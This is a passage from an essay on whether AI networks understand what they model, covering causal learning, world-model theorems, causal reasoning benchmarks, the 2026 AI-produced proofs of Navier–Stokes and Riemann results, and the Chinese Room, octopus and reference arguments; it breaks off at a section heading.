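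This is how scientists concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. They couldn't ethically order people to smoke, so their evidence about people came mainly from observation. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the habit and the disease, as in model B. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a gene that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Most scientists found that hard to believe. The data didn't rule out every version of Fisher's explanation, but together with this judgement of plausibility they made a strong case against it.

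The second premise is false for today's language models. Reading is passive, but much of what people write describes interventions. If a laboratory notebook records that someone set *X* to 1 ten times and *Y* was 1 every time, a network that reads it has strong evidence for model A. Accident reports and court judgments also discuss what would have happened if, for example, a driver had braked earlier.

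Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results. Bareinboim and colleagues list this under "doing". A model that changes a line of code and runs the program again is experimenting on that program. It has probably experimented on software far more than on soil or machinery, but it isn't restricted to watching.

### Do models only repeat what people say about causes?

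In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues accept that text offers a way around the theorem, but they don't think this means language models understand causes. Their example is that air gets colder at higher altitudes. A scientist can measure altitude and temperature in many places and work out that altitude affects temperature, while a language model can read the fact on Wikipedia. In their view, only learning this from measurements counts as understanding.

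They conjecture that a model answers causal questions correctly only because the answers were in its training text and repeating them reduced its training error. This would also explain why models are sometimes wrong, since text contains falsehoods. They acknowledge that they haven't proved this. A proof would require tracing the relevant facts in the training data, which they consider infeasible or at least extremely hard.

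Zečević and colleagues' own tests, which included the now old GPT-3 and GPT-4, don't settle the question either. They asked models questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten causes. GPT-3 got 45% right without examples and 100% right after seeing a few worked examples. GPT-4 got them all right without examples, but the researchers suspected that it had been trained on their questions.

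A better test uses causal facts that nobody has written down. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert who worked with systems of five variables. Each system had different causal links. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see the effects, then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most. During training, the network learned only from records of these actions and never intervened itself.

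In the training systems, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers tested the network on systems in which E depended mainly on D. The network carried out the experiments, found the new link and used it to get close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched several simpler rules, including two based on correlations. It needed to be able to intervene during the test, because observation alone wasn't enough.

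Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It could apply a strategy of experimenting to new cases when its prompt contained a few examples with explanations.

These networks were repeating a method instead of a fact, much like a chemistry student who learns from a textbook to change one thing at a time. She can still use that method to discover things that aren't in the textbook.

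### How people learn about causes

People experiment from infancy, but adults learn most of what they know about causes from other people. Few people who know that smoking causes cancer have studied smokers, and few who know that air gets colder with altitude have measured temperatures up a mountain. If learning such facts from Wikipedia doesn't count as understanding, most human knowledge of causes doesn't count either.

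Even the ability to experiment well is partly taught. Zhe Chen and David Klahr found in 1999 that primary-school children often designed experiments that changed several things at once, which makes it impossible to tell which change caused the result. Many improved after someone explained why they should change only one thing at a time.

A sceptic can respond that people understand what they read about causes because they have pushed and pulled things themselves. This might be true, but the hierarchy theorem doesn't support it. It is a claim about what gives the word "cause" its meaning, which a later section discusses.

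The theorem also gives people no special advantage at the third level. People can't learn what would have happened otherwise from acting alone, just as they can't learn the effects of acting from watching alone. A juror who concludes that a pedestrian would have lived if the driver had braked relies on assumptions about cars and bodies. People may have better assumptions than networks do, but that would be a difference in degree unless networks can't acquire some of them at all.

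### What a capable agent must have learned

Two theorems describe what an agent must have learned if it copes well with new situations. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that has to keep making good decisions after its environment changes.

The coin example shows roughly how this works. Suppose an agent can accept or decline a bet on *Y* before the coin lands. It wins £3 if *Y* is 1 and loses £7 if *Y* is 0. Someone sets *X* to 1 and tells the agent so. In model A, accepting the bet wins £3 for certain. In model B, the average result is

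½ × £3 − ½ × £7 = −£2

so the agent should decline. An agent that reliably chooses correctly in both worlds must have information that distinguishes them, and passive observation of the coin doesn't provide it.

More generally, Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes nearly the best decision after every change of this sort, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions alone. The model covers everything that affects the agent's payoff, including variables the agent can't observe. If the agent always makes the best decision, the reconstruction is exact.

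The theorem requires demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable and random mixtures of those changes, though it can know which change has occurred. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, but must not affect the environment. A doctor who sorts patients by risk fits this description. If she moves to a ward where everyone has received a new treatment, she can keep making good decisions only if she knows how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. The theorem also has exceptions, but only in finely balanced environments.

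Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps. A world model here is a set of predictions about what each action will lead to. For example, to find out how often a robot expects a sticky door to open when pushed, we can offer it two goals. It can turn left and then try to have the door open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or turn right and then try to have it open more than *k* times. A capable robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from right to left when *k* reaches about 70, the door opens on roughly 70% of pushes.

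In general, suppose the agent can pursue goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. If an action really leads to some result with probability *P*, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices is off by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If a door opens half the time and the agent is perfect, goals of 51 steps are enough to estimate the probability that it opens to within 0.1. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes goals of 5,001 steps. The exception is an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, which can act perfectly without its choices revealing any such model.

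The proof assumes that the agent doesn't act at random and can see the full state of its environment. It also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and rules that never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

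Neither theorem proves that today's networks have causal models, because no network or person copes with every change or achieves every goal. Richens and Everitt also point out that training can't produce a robust agent if the training data don't contain enough information to work out the causes. And even if we can recover a model from an agent's choices, the agent may not use that model to plan.

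The recovered models are also limited. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent can pursue every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. The 2024 theorem does recover such links, but only enough to answer questions about interventions, not to determine whether the patient in the trial would have lived.

A sceptic who accepts that a network copes with changes as broadly as the 2024 theorem requires can't also maintain that it has learned only correlations. To defend that claim, the sceptic has to show by experiment that networks are less robust than that.

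### Tests of current models

High scores on causal questions can be misleading. CLADDER is a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels, and recent reasoning models regularly get more than 90% right. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that a random forest, a simple statistical method, could get 87% right using superficial features of the questions. For example, many questions give the probability of an outcome with and without a supposed cause, then ask whether an intervention would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer to these questions, but in the example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the same comparison would lead to choosing the deadly drug.

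When Clarke and colleagues removed the description of what causes what, which a formal solution requires, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This isn't conclusive, because a person given an incomplete question may also fill the gap with a natural assumption and be right. It is harder to explain why models that scored high on CLADDER did no better than guessing on CounterBench, a similar set of questions. The researchers think the models probably learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of it in their training data.

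*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find causes by experiment. In the main task, a production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has started to perform badly. The model has 15 experiments to find out why, with about 25 controls to choose from. To pass, it must recommend a fix that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the cause. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

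The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating what people have written about greenhouses. How often a model found a working fix depended heavily on the problem:

| Problem | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting affects the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control improves the reported result but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
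| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two independent causes both need fixing | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the two GPT models come from only six systems of each type, with three attempts at each. Even so, GPT-6 Astra found a working fix more than half the time when the correlation pointed in the wrong direction, and a learner that knew only correlations should do badly in those cases.

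Answering causal questions and deciding what to investigate also seem to be separate skills. In a second task, the models answered questions that already specified what to compare. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 50 of the simpler ones right, while GPT-6 Astra got 62% with the same setup. In the repair task, the strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination. They also had to rely on their own notes and stored data to remember earlier results. The researchers report no human scores, so the failures don't show that people would do better.

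### Who the theorem applies to

The hierarchy theorem does establish a gap that more data of the same kind can't close. Watching the coin a million times brings someone no closer to telling model A from model B than watching it ten times. But the gap is between the kind of question and the kind of data available to answer it, and it is the same for every learner. A network that can set *X* will probably find the answer within a few trials, even though a person who can only watch the coin can't find it at all.

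The theorem therefore separates networks from people only where the networks have just passive observations and people have more. The network that learned to predict orbits may be such a case, since it trained only on the positions of planets. Newton couldn't move planets either, but he experimented with pendulums and assumed that planets obeyed the same laws of motion. The orbit network had no data from such experiments, whereas a language model can at least train on written accounts of Newton's.

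## Explanation: knowing why something is true

A learner could predict the result of every intervention and still be unable to explain why it happens. Some philosophers and scientists think human understanding consists in having explanations, and that keeping track of the world's states is never enough to provide one.

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) defend part of this view in *Beyond World Models*, using three cases from earlier thinkers. They argue that a network could have a world model, covering both states and the rules by which they change, without understanding what it models. They don't argue that AI is incapable of understanding.

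### The domino that never falls

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer that tests whether a number is prime. It is built from dominoes that spring back up shortly after they fall, so signals can travel along chains of them, split, join and go round in loops. To test 641, someone lines up 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first. Loops of dominoes then look for divisors. A signal runs down a "divisor stretch" if they find one and a "prime stretch" if they don't.

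Suppose an onlooker points to a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls. We could answer that 641 is prime. This is a much better answer than saying that the domino's neighbour never falls, because she can then ask the same question about the neighbour. If we keep tracing causes backwards, we end up saying that none of the chains set off by the first domino includes this one. Gupta and Pruthi hold that no amount of tracking dominoes would reveal the better answer.

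A perfect simulation of the dominoes would correctly show this domino standing, and someone could run it again with 642 dominoes and watch the domino fall. But each run answers only one "what if" question, and nothing in the simulation connects the answers. A person who knows about primes can tell without running anything that the domino will fall for 642 and stand for 643, and that a machine made of water pipes following the same procedure would give the same results.

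### Checking a proof and understanding it

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. Suppose a finite list contained every prime. Multiply the primes on the list together and add 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. A reader can check every step and still wonder how anyone thought of adding 1. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in that order, as well as that each step is correct.

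A more extreme example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof from 1990. The theorem is that every prime *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares, as 13 is 3² + 2². Zagier considers all the triples of positive whole numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) for which

*x*² + 4*yz* = *p*

For 13 these are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). He then gives a rule, made up of three formulas, that pairs off all the triples except one, so the number of triples is always odd. For 13, it pairs the last two and leaves (1, 1, 3). A second rule swaps *y* and *z*. Because the number of triples is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged, and that triple has *y* = *z*. This means *p* = *x*² + (2*y*)². For 13 the unchanged triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 3² + 2².

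The three formulas are routine to check, but they seem to come from nowhere. Mathematicians later found a picture that shows where they come from, though the proof was already valid without it. Each triple describes a square with sides of length *x* and four *y*-by-*z* rectangles around it, like the sails of a windmill. Most of these shapes can be cut into a square and four rectangles in two ways, and Zagier's first rule switches between them.

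Gupta and Pruthi list abilities that the philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad associates with understanding a proof, such as picking out the key step, explaining why a step was natural, and outlining the strategy. A system that only checks one step after another has none of these abilities. This doesn't tell us whether any particular network only checks steps, but one can test a network for each of them.

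### What Bohr's atom was for

In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that electrons circle the nucleus of an atom only in certain orbits and can jump between them. When an electron jumps inwards, the atom loses energy and gives off light with the frequency

frequency = (*E*outer − *E*inner)/*h*

where the *E*'s are the energies of the two orbits and *h* is Planck's constant. In hydrogen, a jump from the third orbit to the second always gives red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres.

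Bohr proposed this odd behaviour for electrons to explain why heated elements give off light only in sharp lines of particular colours, when classical physics predicted a continuous spread. Karl Popper argued that someone who can picture the orbits but has never heard of the lines doesn't understand the theory as the solution to a problem.

Popper's point is nearly true by definition, and many physics students would fail its standard for much of what they have learned. It also gives little reason to doubt language models in particular, because textbooks usually introduce Bohr's atom through the spectral lines it was meant to explain. The point applies better to the network that learned to predict orbits, which was given the positions of planets but not the problem that a theory of gravity was meant to solve.

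### Putting the understanding into the states

The natural reply to all three cases is that a world model could contain abstract facts as well as physical ones. "641 is prime" could be one of its states, linked to the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a state can be anything, including a strategy or the history of a problem, then any failure to capture understanding can be fixed by adding another state. The theory would then be empty, amounting only to the claim that world models capture understanding "if we put understanding into the states".

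This is a good objection to a philosopher who adds states after seeing where the theory fails. It is less convincing against a researcher who looks for a particular abstract state in a network, because she may not find it. She could test for primality with probes and edits, as researchers did for the board in Othello-GPT. Templeton and colleagues did something similar with addition in Claude. When they artificially activated one feature, the model treated a multiplication as a sum. Networks therefore aren't limited to tracking physical states, though a feature for addition is much less than an explanation.

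### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes a good explanation as one that is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to account for. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, but another god would have served just as well. The tilt of the earth's axis is harder to replace, because it also implies that the southern hemisphere has its summer during the northern winter. Deutsch thinks that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, and that a being either has this ability or lacks it.

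His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and the human brain is a universal computer.
2. So if some other being could understand a thing, people could carry out the same computation, though they might need more time and extra memory.
3. So nothing that can be understood is beyond people in principle.
4. Universality doesn't come in degrees, so no being is partly a universal explainer.

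Deutsch relies on examples from history for the last step. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, whereas ten digits and a rule about their positions can represent any whole number. A small improvement took people from a limited system to an unlimited one, and he believes something similar happened in the evolution of the mind.

If Deutsch is right, Hinton must be wrong to predict that AI will understand things that people never will. But Deutsch argued in a 2012 essay for *Aeon* that an artificial explainer must be possible, since computers are universal too, and that only a single idea might be missing. In Adler's terms, this looks like a superficial difference in kind, because a small change in the program would produce the new ability. Deutsch does deny that improving existing programs brings us any closer to it.

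The step from computing to understanding is the weakest part of Deutsch's argument. A clerk could check Zagier's formulas for prime after prime, or work through a far longer proof line by line, without understanding either. Poincaré's distinction counts against Deutsch on this point. Deutsch could answer that understanding requires running the right program as one's own thought, not just following it on paper. But he would then have to show that human minds can run any such program in this way, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

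The argument also doesn't distinguish people from laptops, which are universal computers too. Deutsch accepts that the difference lies in the program and that nobody knows what that program is, so it is hard to say whether a given language model has it.

Even if universality is all or nothing, the ability to explain may come in degrees. Roman numerals can't represent every number conveniently, but they represent 641 perfectly well as DCXLI. Similarly, a network could have good explanations in arithmetic and none in biology. It would lack the universality that Deutsch says people have, but it would still understand something.

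Deutsch would accept that a program thinks if it created the knowledge in its output. He doesn't accept conversation as proof, because the programmers may have created that knowledge, as they did for the puns of Block's conversation machine. To judge who created it, he says, we need an explanation of how the output came about. With language models, the credit may also belong to the people who wrote the training text, but hardly for answers that nobody had written down, and AI systems produced hundreds of those in 2026.

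### The proofs of 2026

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had each offered a million-dollar prize. Its proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth force acts on the fluid. According to *The AI maths crisis* (Datta, 2026), 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, or about a century of agent time if all of them ran throughout. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released an AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise without an outside force.

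On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a single unpublished model, grouped into 372 families of results. Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and that a solution took three hours' worth of computing on average. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Indian Express reports that 42% of the remaining main results have a computer-checked proof.

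The most famous result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and describes how the primes are spread out. If *N*(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, and li(*x*) is a smooth estimate of that number, the hypothesis implies that for all but small *x*

|*N*(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* · ln *x* / (8π)

There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and this formula guarantees that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the full hypothesis and posted the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

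Alpöge didn't publish a readable version. He first said that Claude's description in ordinary language ran to over 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that mathematicians know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

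### Whether people understand the proofs

Those who debate these results often confuse whether people understand the proofs with whether the systems that found them do. Mathematicians have written mostly about the first question.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish an answer from a solution. A logical proof is one where a machine can check that the conclusion follows, and an intelligible proof is one that contains ideas mathematicians can grasp, share and build on. Long logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could construct one without grasping the ideas behind it. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes was clearly a logical proof, but De Toffoli and Duede doubted that it was an intelligible one. They expect future systems to produce proofs that are both checked and intelligible.

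De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, add that a mathematician can normally go through a proof herself, which gives her a reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone. Nobody can go through 17 million lines. But "empty" seems too strong, because mathematicians had already proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer need the assumption.

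Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a related complaint in a letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, posted by one of them, Terence Tao (2026). They wrote that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing verdicts on whether statements are true or false could harm the field. Tao developed this point in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) argued that problem-solving was a good proxy for the deeper goals of mathematics while proofs were scarce, but stopped being one when they became abundant. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but aren't destinations.

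Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives a good example of what people gain by working on a problem. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and wrote out the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, which differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6. He noticed that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant, *n*!, and this helped him years later when he studied polynomials. He still didn't sign the letter, because many mathematicians, including himself, care about solving problems and value concepts mainly as a means to that.

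Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof was written by many people and runs to thousands of pages, more than any one of them can absorb. Relying on proofs that no one fully grasps is therefore not completely new, although each part of this one had an author who understood it.

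### Whether the systems understand them

An unreadable proof is poor evidence that its author understood nothing, since people who understand a subject can also write badly. A readable proof would not show that its author understood it either, as Claude's textbook account of how it adds 36 and 59 makes clear. Whether people learn why a theorem is true can even be unrelated to whether an AI understands it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that proof is correct, people may learn from it why the hypothesis is true without learning anything about whether Claude understands why.

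In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Datta counts this as a proof without a "why". Nobody had reason to credit the computer with understanding, because Appel and Haken had worked out which cases to check and what to check them for. The 2026 systems did much of that kind of work themselves.

The Navier–Stokes proof of September is hard to interpret. OpenAI's 166-page paper contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. The Indian Express also mentions a preprint's argument that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the paper. If so, the paper isn't a reliable guide to how the system established the result, though people also change arguments when they translate them into Lean.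 It is also unclear what "the system" is, since it included 10,000 agents and possibly none of them ever had the whole argument, as with the mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying the unusual approach that he and Alpöge had developed, which OpenAI denies. So the proof shows that a large group of agents can complete a very difficult argument, but it is weak evidence that they came up with the central idea.

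The 722 manuscripts are better evidence of breadth. One model solved or made progress on problems in many fields, mostly without guidance, and no stored list could have contained the answers. It succeeded on fewer than one problem in ten, but these were problems on which specialists had failed. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026), written just before the release, describes the AI solutions up to then as "cobbling together available techniques". Similarly, Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that he thought the quasi-Riemann proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. Combining known methods can still involve understanding, since someone who sees that two methods fit together, when the experts had not, has usually grasped something about both. But a model might also find the right combination by trying an enormous number of them, and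 the finished proof doesn't show which happened.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". So if anyone understood those steps when the proof came out, it was Claude.

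Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's method to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. To Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, the proof appears to have needed no new kind of mathematics. But Claude couldn't have found it by search alone. Even with only ten sensible moves at each step, a proof of 100 steps would be one of 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so Claude must be very good at picking promising moves. Deep Blue judged positions by rules that people had written or tuned, whereas Claude learned from examples and rewards how to judge mathematical steps. It may have grasped why certain methods work, acquired a vast stock of heuristics, or done some of both.

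Alpöge has said that he deliberately let the proof grow to 60,000 pages and expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. Its length may therefore be weak evidence of heuristics, even though a person who understands a subject can usually say what matters more briefly. Whether the proof contains new concepts is more important. In March, Tao had expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Keating's first impression was that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann one, while his Oxford colleague James Maynard thought it too early to tell how much of it was conceptual.

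A smaller result from August may be more revealing. Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but made progress on a related question about the zeta function, which Riemann used to study primes. Maynard told Scientific American that the problem needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". According to Anthropic, Claude volunteered to write up its findings and recommended that a number theorist check them. Recognising that a by-product is worth a paper is close to the ability Avigad describes of picking out what matters in an argument.

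It also challenges Deutsch's view. The idea seems to have been new, so by his test Claude created knowledge. If the idea was an explanation, and the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, then Claude already has the whole ability and can in principle explain anything. Deutsch could avoid this conclusion by saying that a new idea in a proof isn't yet an explanation. That distinction is reasonable, but it would also exclude much of what human mathematicians publish from counting as explanation.

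### What training rewards

If the systems are better at proving than at explaining, their training may be part of the reason. Lean can check a proof automatically, so developers can reward a model for correct proofs as often as they like. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants mathematicians to give more credit for "motivated explanations", which show how anyone would have thought of an idea. Such an explanation may start from a simple attempt that fails, and it introduces a definition only when the reader can see the need for it. Sanderson doesn't expect there will ever be a program that can check these explanations the way Lean checks proofs.

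Avigad suspects that rewarding models only for final success makes them superhumanly clever but may leave out creativity and higher-level strategy. His example is the 1850s lecture in which Bernhard Riemann laid the foundations of a new geometry. Einstein needed that geometry for general relativity about sixty years later, too late for any training scheme to reward it. But Riemann didn't learn from that reward either. He died in 1866, two years before the lecture appeared in print, so he must have become able to write it by learning other things.

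## Meaning and reasons: arguments that no generalisation is enough

Some philosophers would deny that a network understood anything even if it could handle every new case that a person can, from unfamiliar games to open problems in mathematics. In their view, right answers don't guarantee that its words are about the world, that it can answer for what it says, or that it feels anything.

### The Chinese Room

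In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese characters, and the rules tell him which characters to send back. He knows no Chinese and identifies the characters only by their shapes. Without knowing it, he is answering questions about stories, such as whether a man ate his burnt hamburger before storming out of a restaurant. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what they mean.

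Searle was attacking "strong AI", the view that running the right program is enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises his reasoning roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

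Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English well, French less well, German still less and Chinese not at all. He thought a computer's understanding was like his understanding of Chinese, "zero" and not just incomplete.

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only part of a system that includes the rule book, the stored characters and the paper he works on. The whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although none of her nerve cells do. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

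Something inside Searle could understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. John Haugeland argued that Searle would merely be implementing another mind, so we couldn't infer what that mind understood from Searle's own ignorance of Chinese.

Searle found this absurd. If we accept it, he argued, we might as well say that his stomach understands things, since we can also describe digestion as information processing. The obvious answer is that a stomach can't answer questions about hamburgers. Searle replied that the characters carry information only for the people outside the room, so for the system they are no different from food. But he was assuming that nothing in the system gives the characters meaning, which is what he was trying to prove.

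Our intuitions about the room are also hard to trust when the program is a language model. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token performs roughly two trillion multiplications and additions to produce it. At one operation per second, Searle would need more than 60,000 years per token. His argument only requires this to be possible in principle, but nobody has a reliable sense of what such a process would involve. The systems reply shows that Searle's ignorance of Chinese leaves open whether the whole system understands it, though it doesn't prove that the system does.

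Searle thought machines could think, since he considered people to be machines, but he argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A program is only a formal pattern, which could run on anything, even an arrangement of water pipes. His argument therefore applies to any network that runs as a program, however it learned, and even to a perfect simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain. It wouldn't apply to an artificial network that physically had whatever powers allow brains to understand. He said that which materials have those powers is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. Test scores can't help answer it, because the Chinese room is assumed to get every answer right.

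### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a narrower argument, about training. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies in place of one speaker. It does well at small talk, but it has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it can't help when the other speaker asks for advice on her coconut catapult or on fighting off a bear with sticks.

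Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate, which concerns things outside language. Their argument is then:

1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text encounters nothing but expressions.
3. A learner can't work out a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it sees.

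Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, and they expected its answers to show this. They told GPT-2, a model from 2019, that they were being chased by a bear and had only sticks, and asked what to do. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models usually give sensible answers to such questions, so either the prediction was wrong or these models have learned from more than text.

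Bender and Koller said that their argument doesn't cover systems whose training includes something beyond form. They accepted, for instance, that a model could learn something about what computer programs mean from tests that pair inputs with the correct outputs. Developers now train many models on images, people's ratings and the results of running code, so even if the argument is sound, it applies to few of the leading models.

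The third premise is also too strong, because the structure of language partly mirrors the structure of the world. In a 2022 experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 the red, green and blue values of some colours. It then did well at producing the values for other colour words. It had apparently learned from text how colours resemble one another, and needed only a few examples to link those similarities to the values.

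*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) considers a stronger version of the story, in which the octopus always replies sensibly. Its messages still seem to mean nothing to it. The octopus is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each string of characters is defined only by other strings. Better chatbots could not refute this version, because the octopus in it already makes no mistakes.

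### Words with a history

One reply is that text is already connected to the world, whether or not its reader can trace the connections. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student, Luke, who texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, when in fact Gödel did. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would be saying nothing, but Luke says something false about Peano, even though all he has ever read about him is one mistaken sentence. He can refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech.

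Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a language model's words can refer if the model belongs to such a community. They don't claim to have proved that it does, but they think it looks much more like Luke than like the ants. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also holds that relations to the outside world determine what words are about, and it rejects looking for what they are about in a system's internal computations.

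This weakens the octopus argument, but it doesn't show that models understand what they say. Luke refers to Peano but understands almost nothing about him. And if reference depends on history, testing a network can't settle what its words refer to. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid people call "water" has a different chemical composition. Two identical networks, one trained on each planet, would give the same answers but refer to different liquids.

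Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the community's history isn't enough because meaning also depends on a speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would say that her statement is false, so what she meant by "bat" affects what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye believe that language models have no such intentions, and conclude that the models' sentences have no meaning.

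Experiments could at least show whether a model has something that plays the same role as an intention. To translate Sita's sentence into French, the model must select either *chauve-souris* (the animal) or *batte* (the sports equipment). Researchers could look for an internal state that controls both this choice and the model's later output about the bat, then edit that state and see whether the two change together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that such a state is an intention, but they would have to explain what it lacks.

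### What internal states are for

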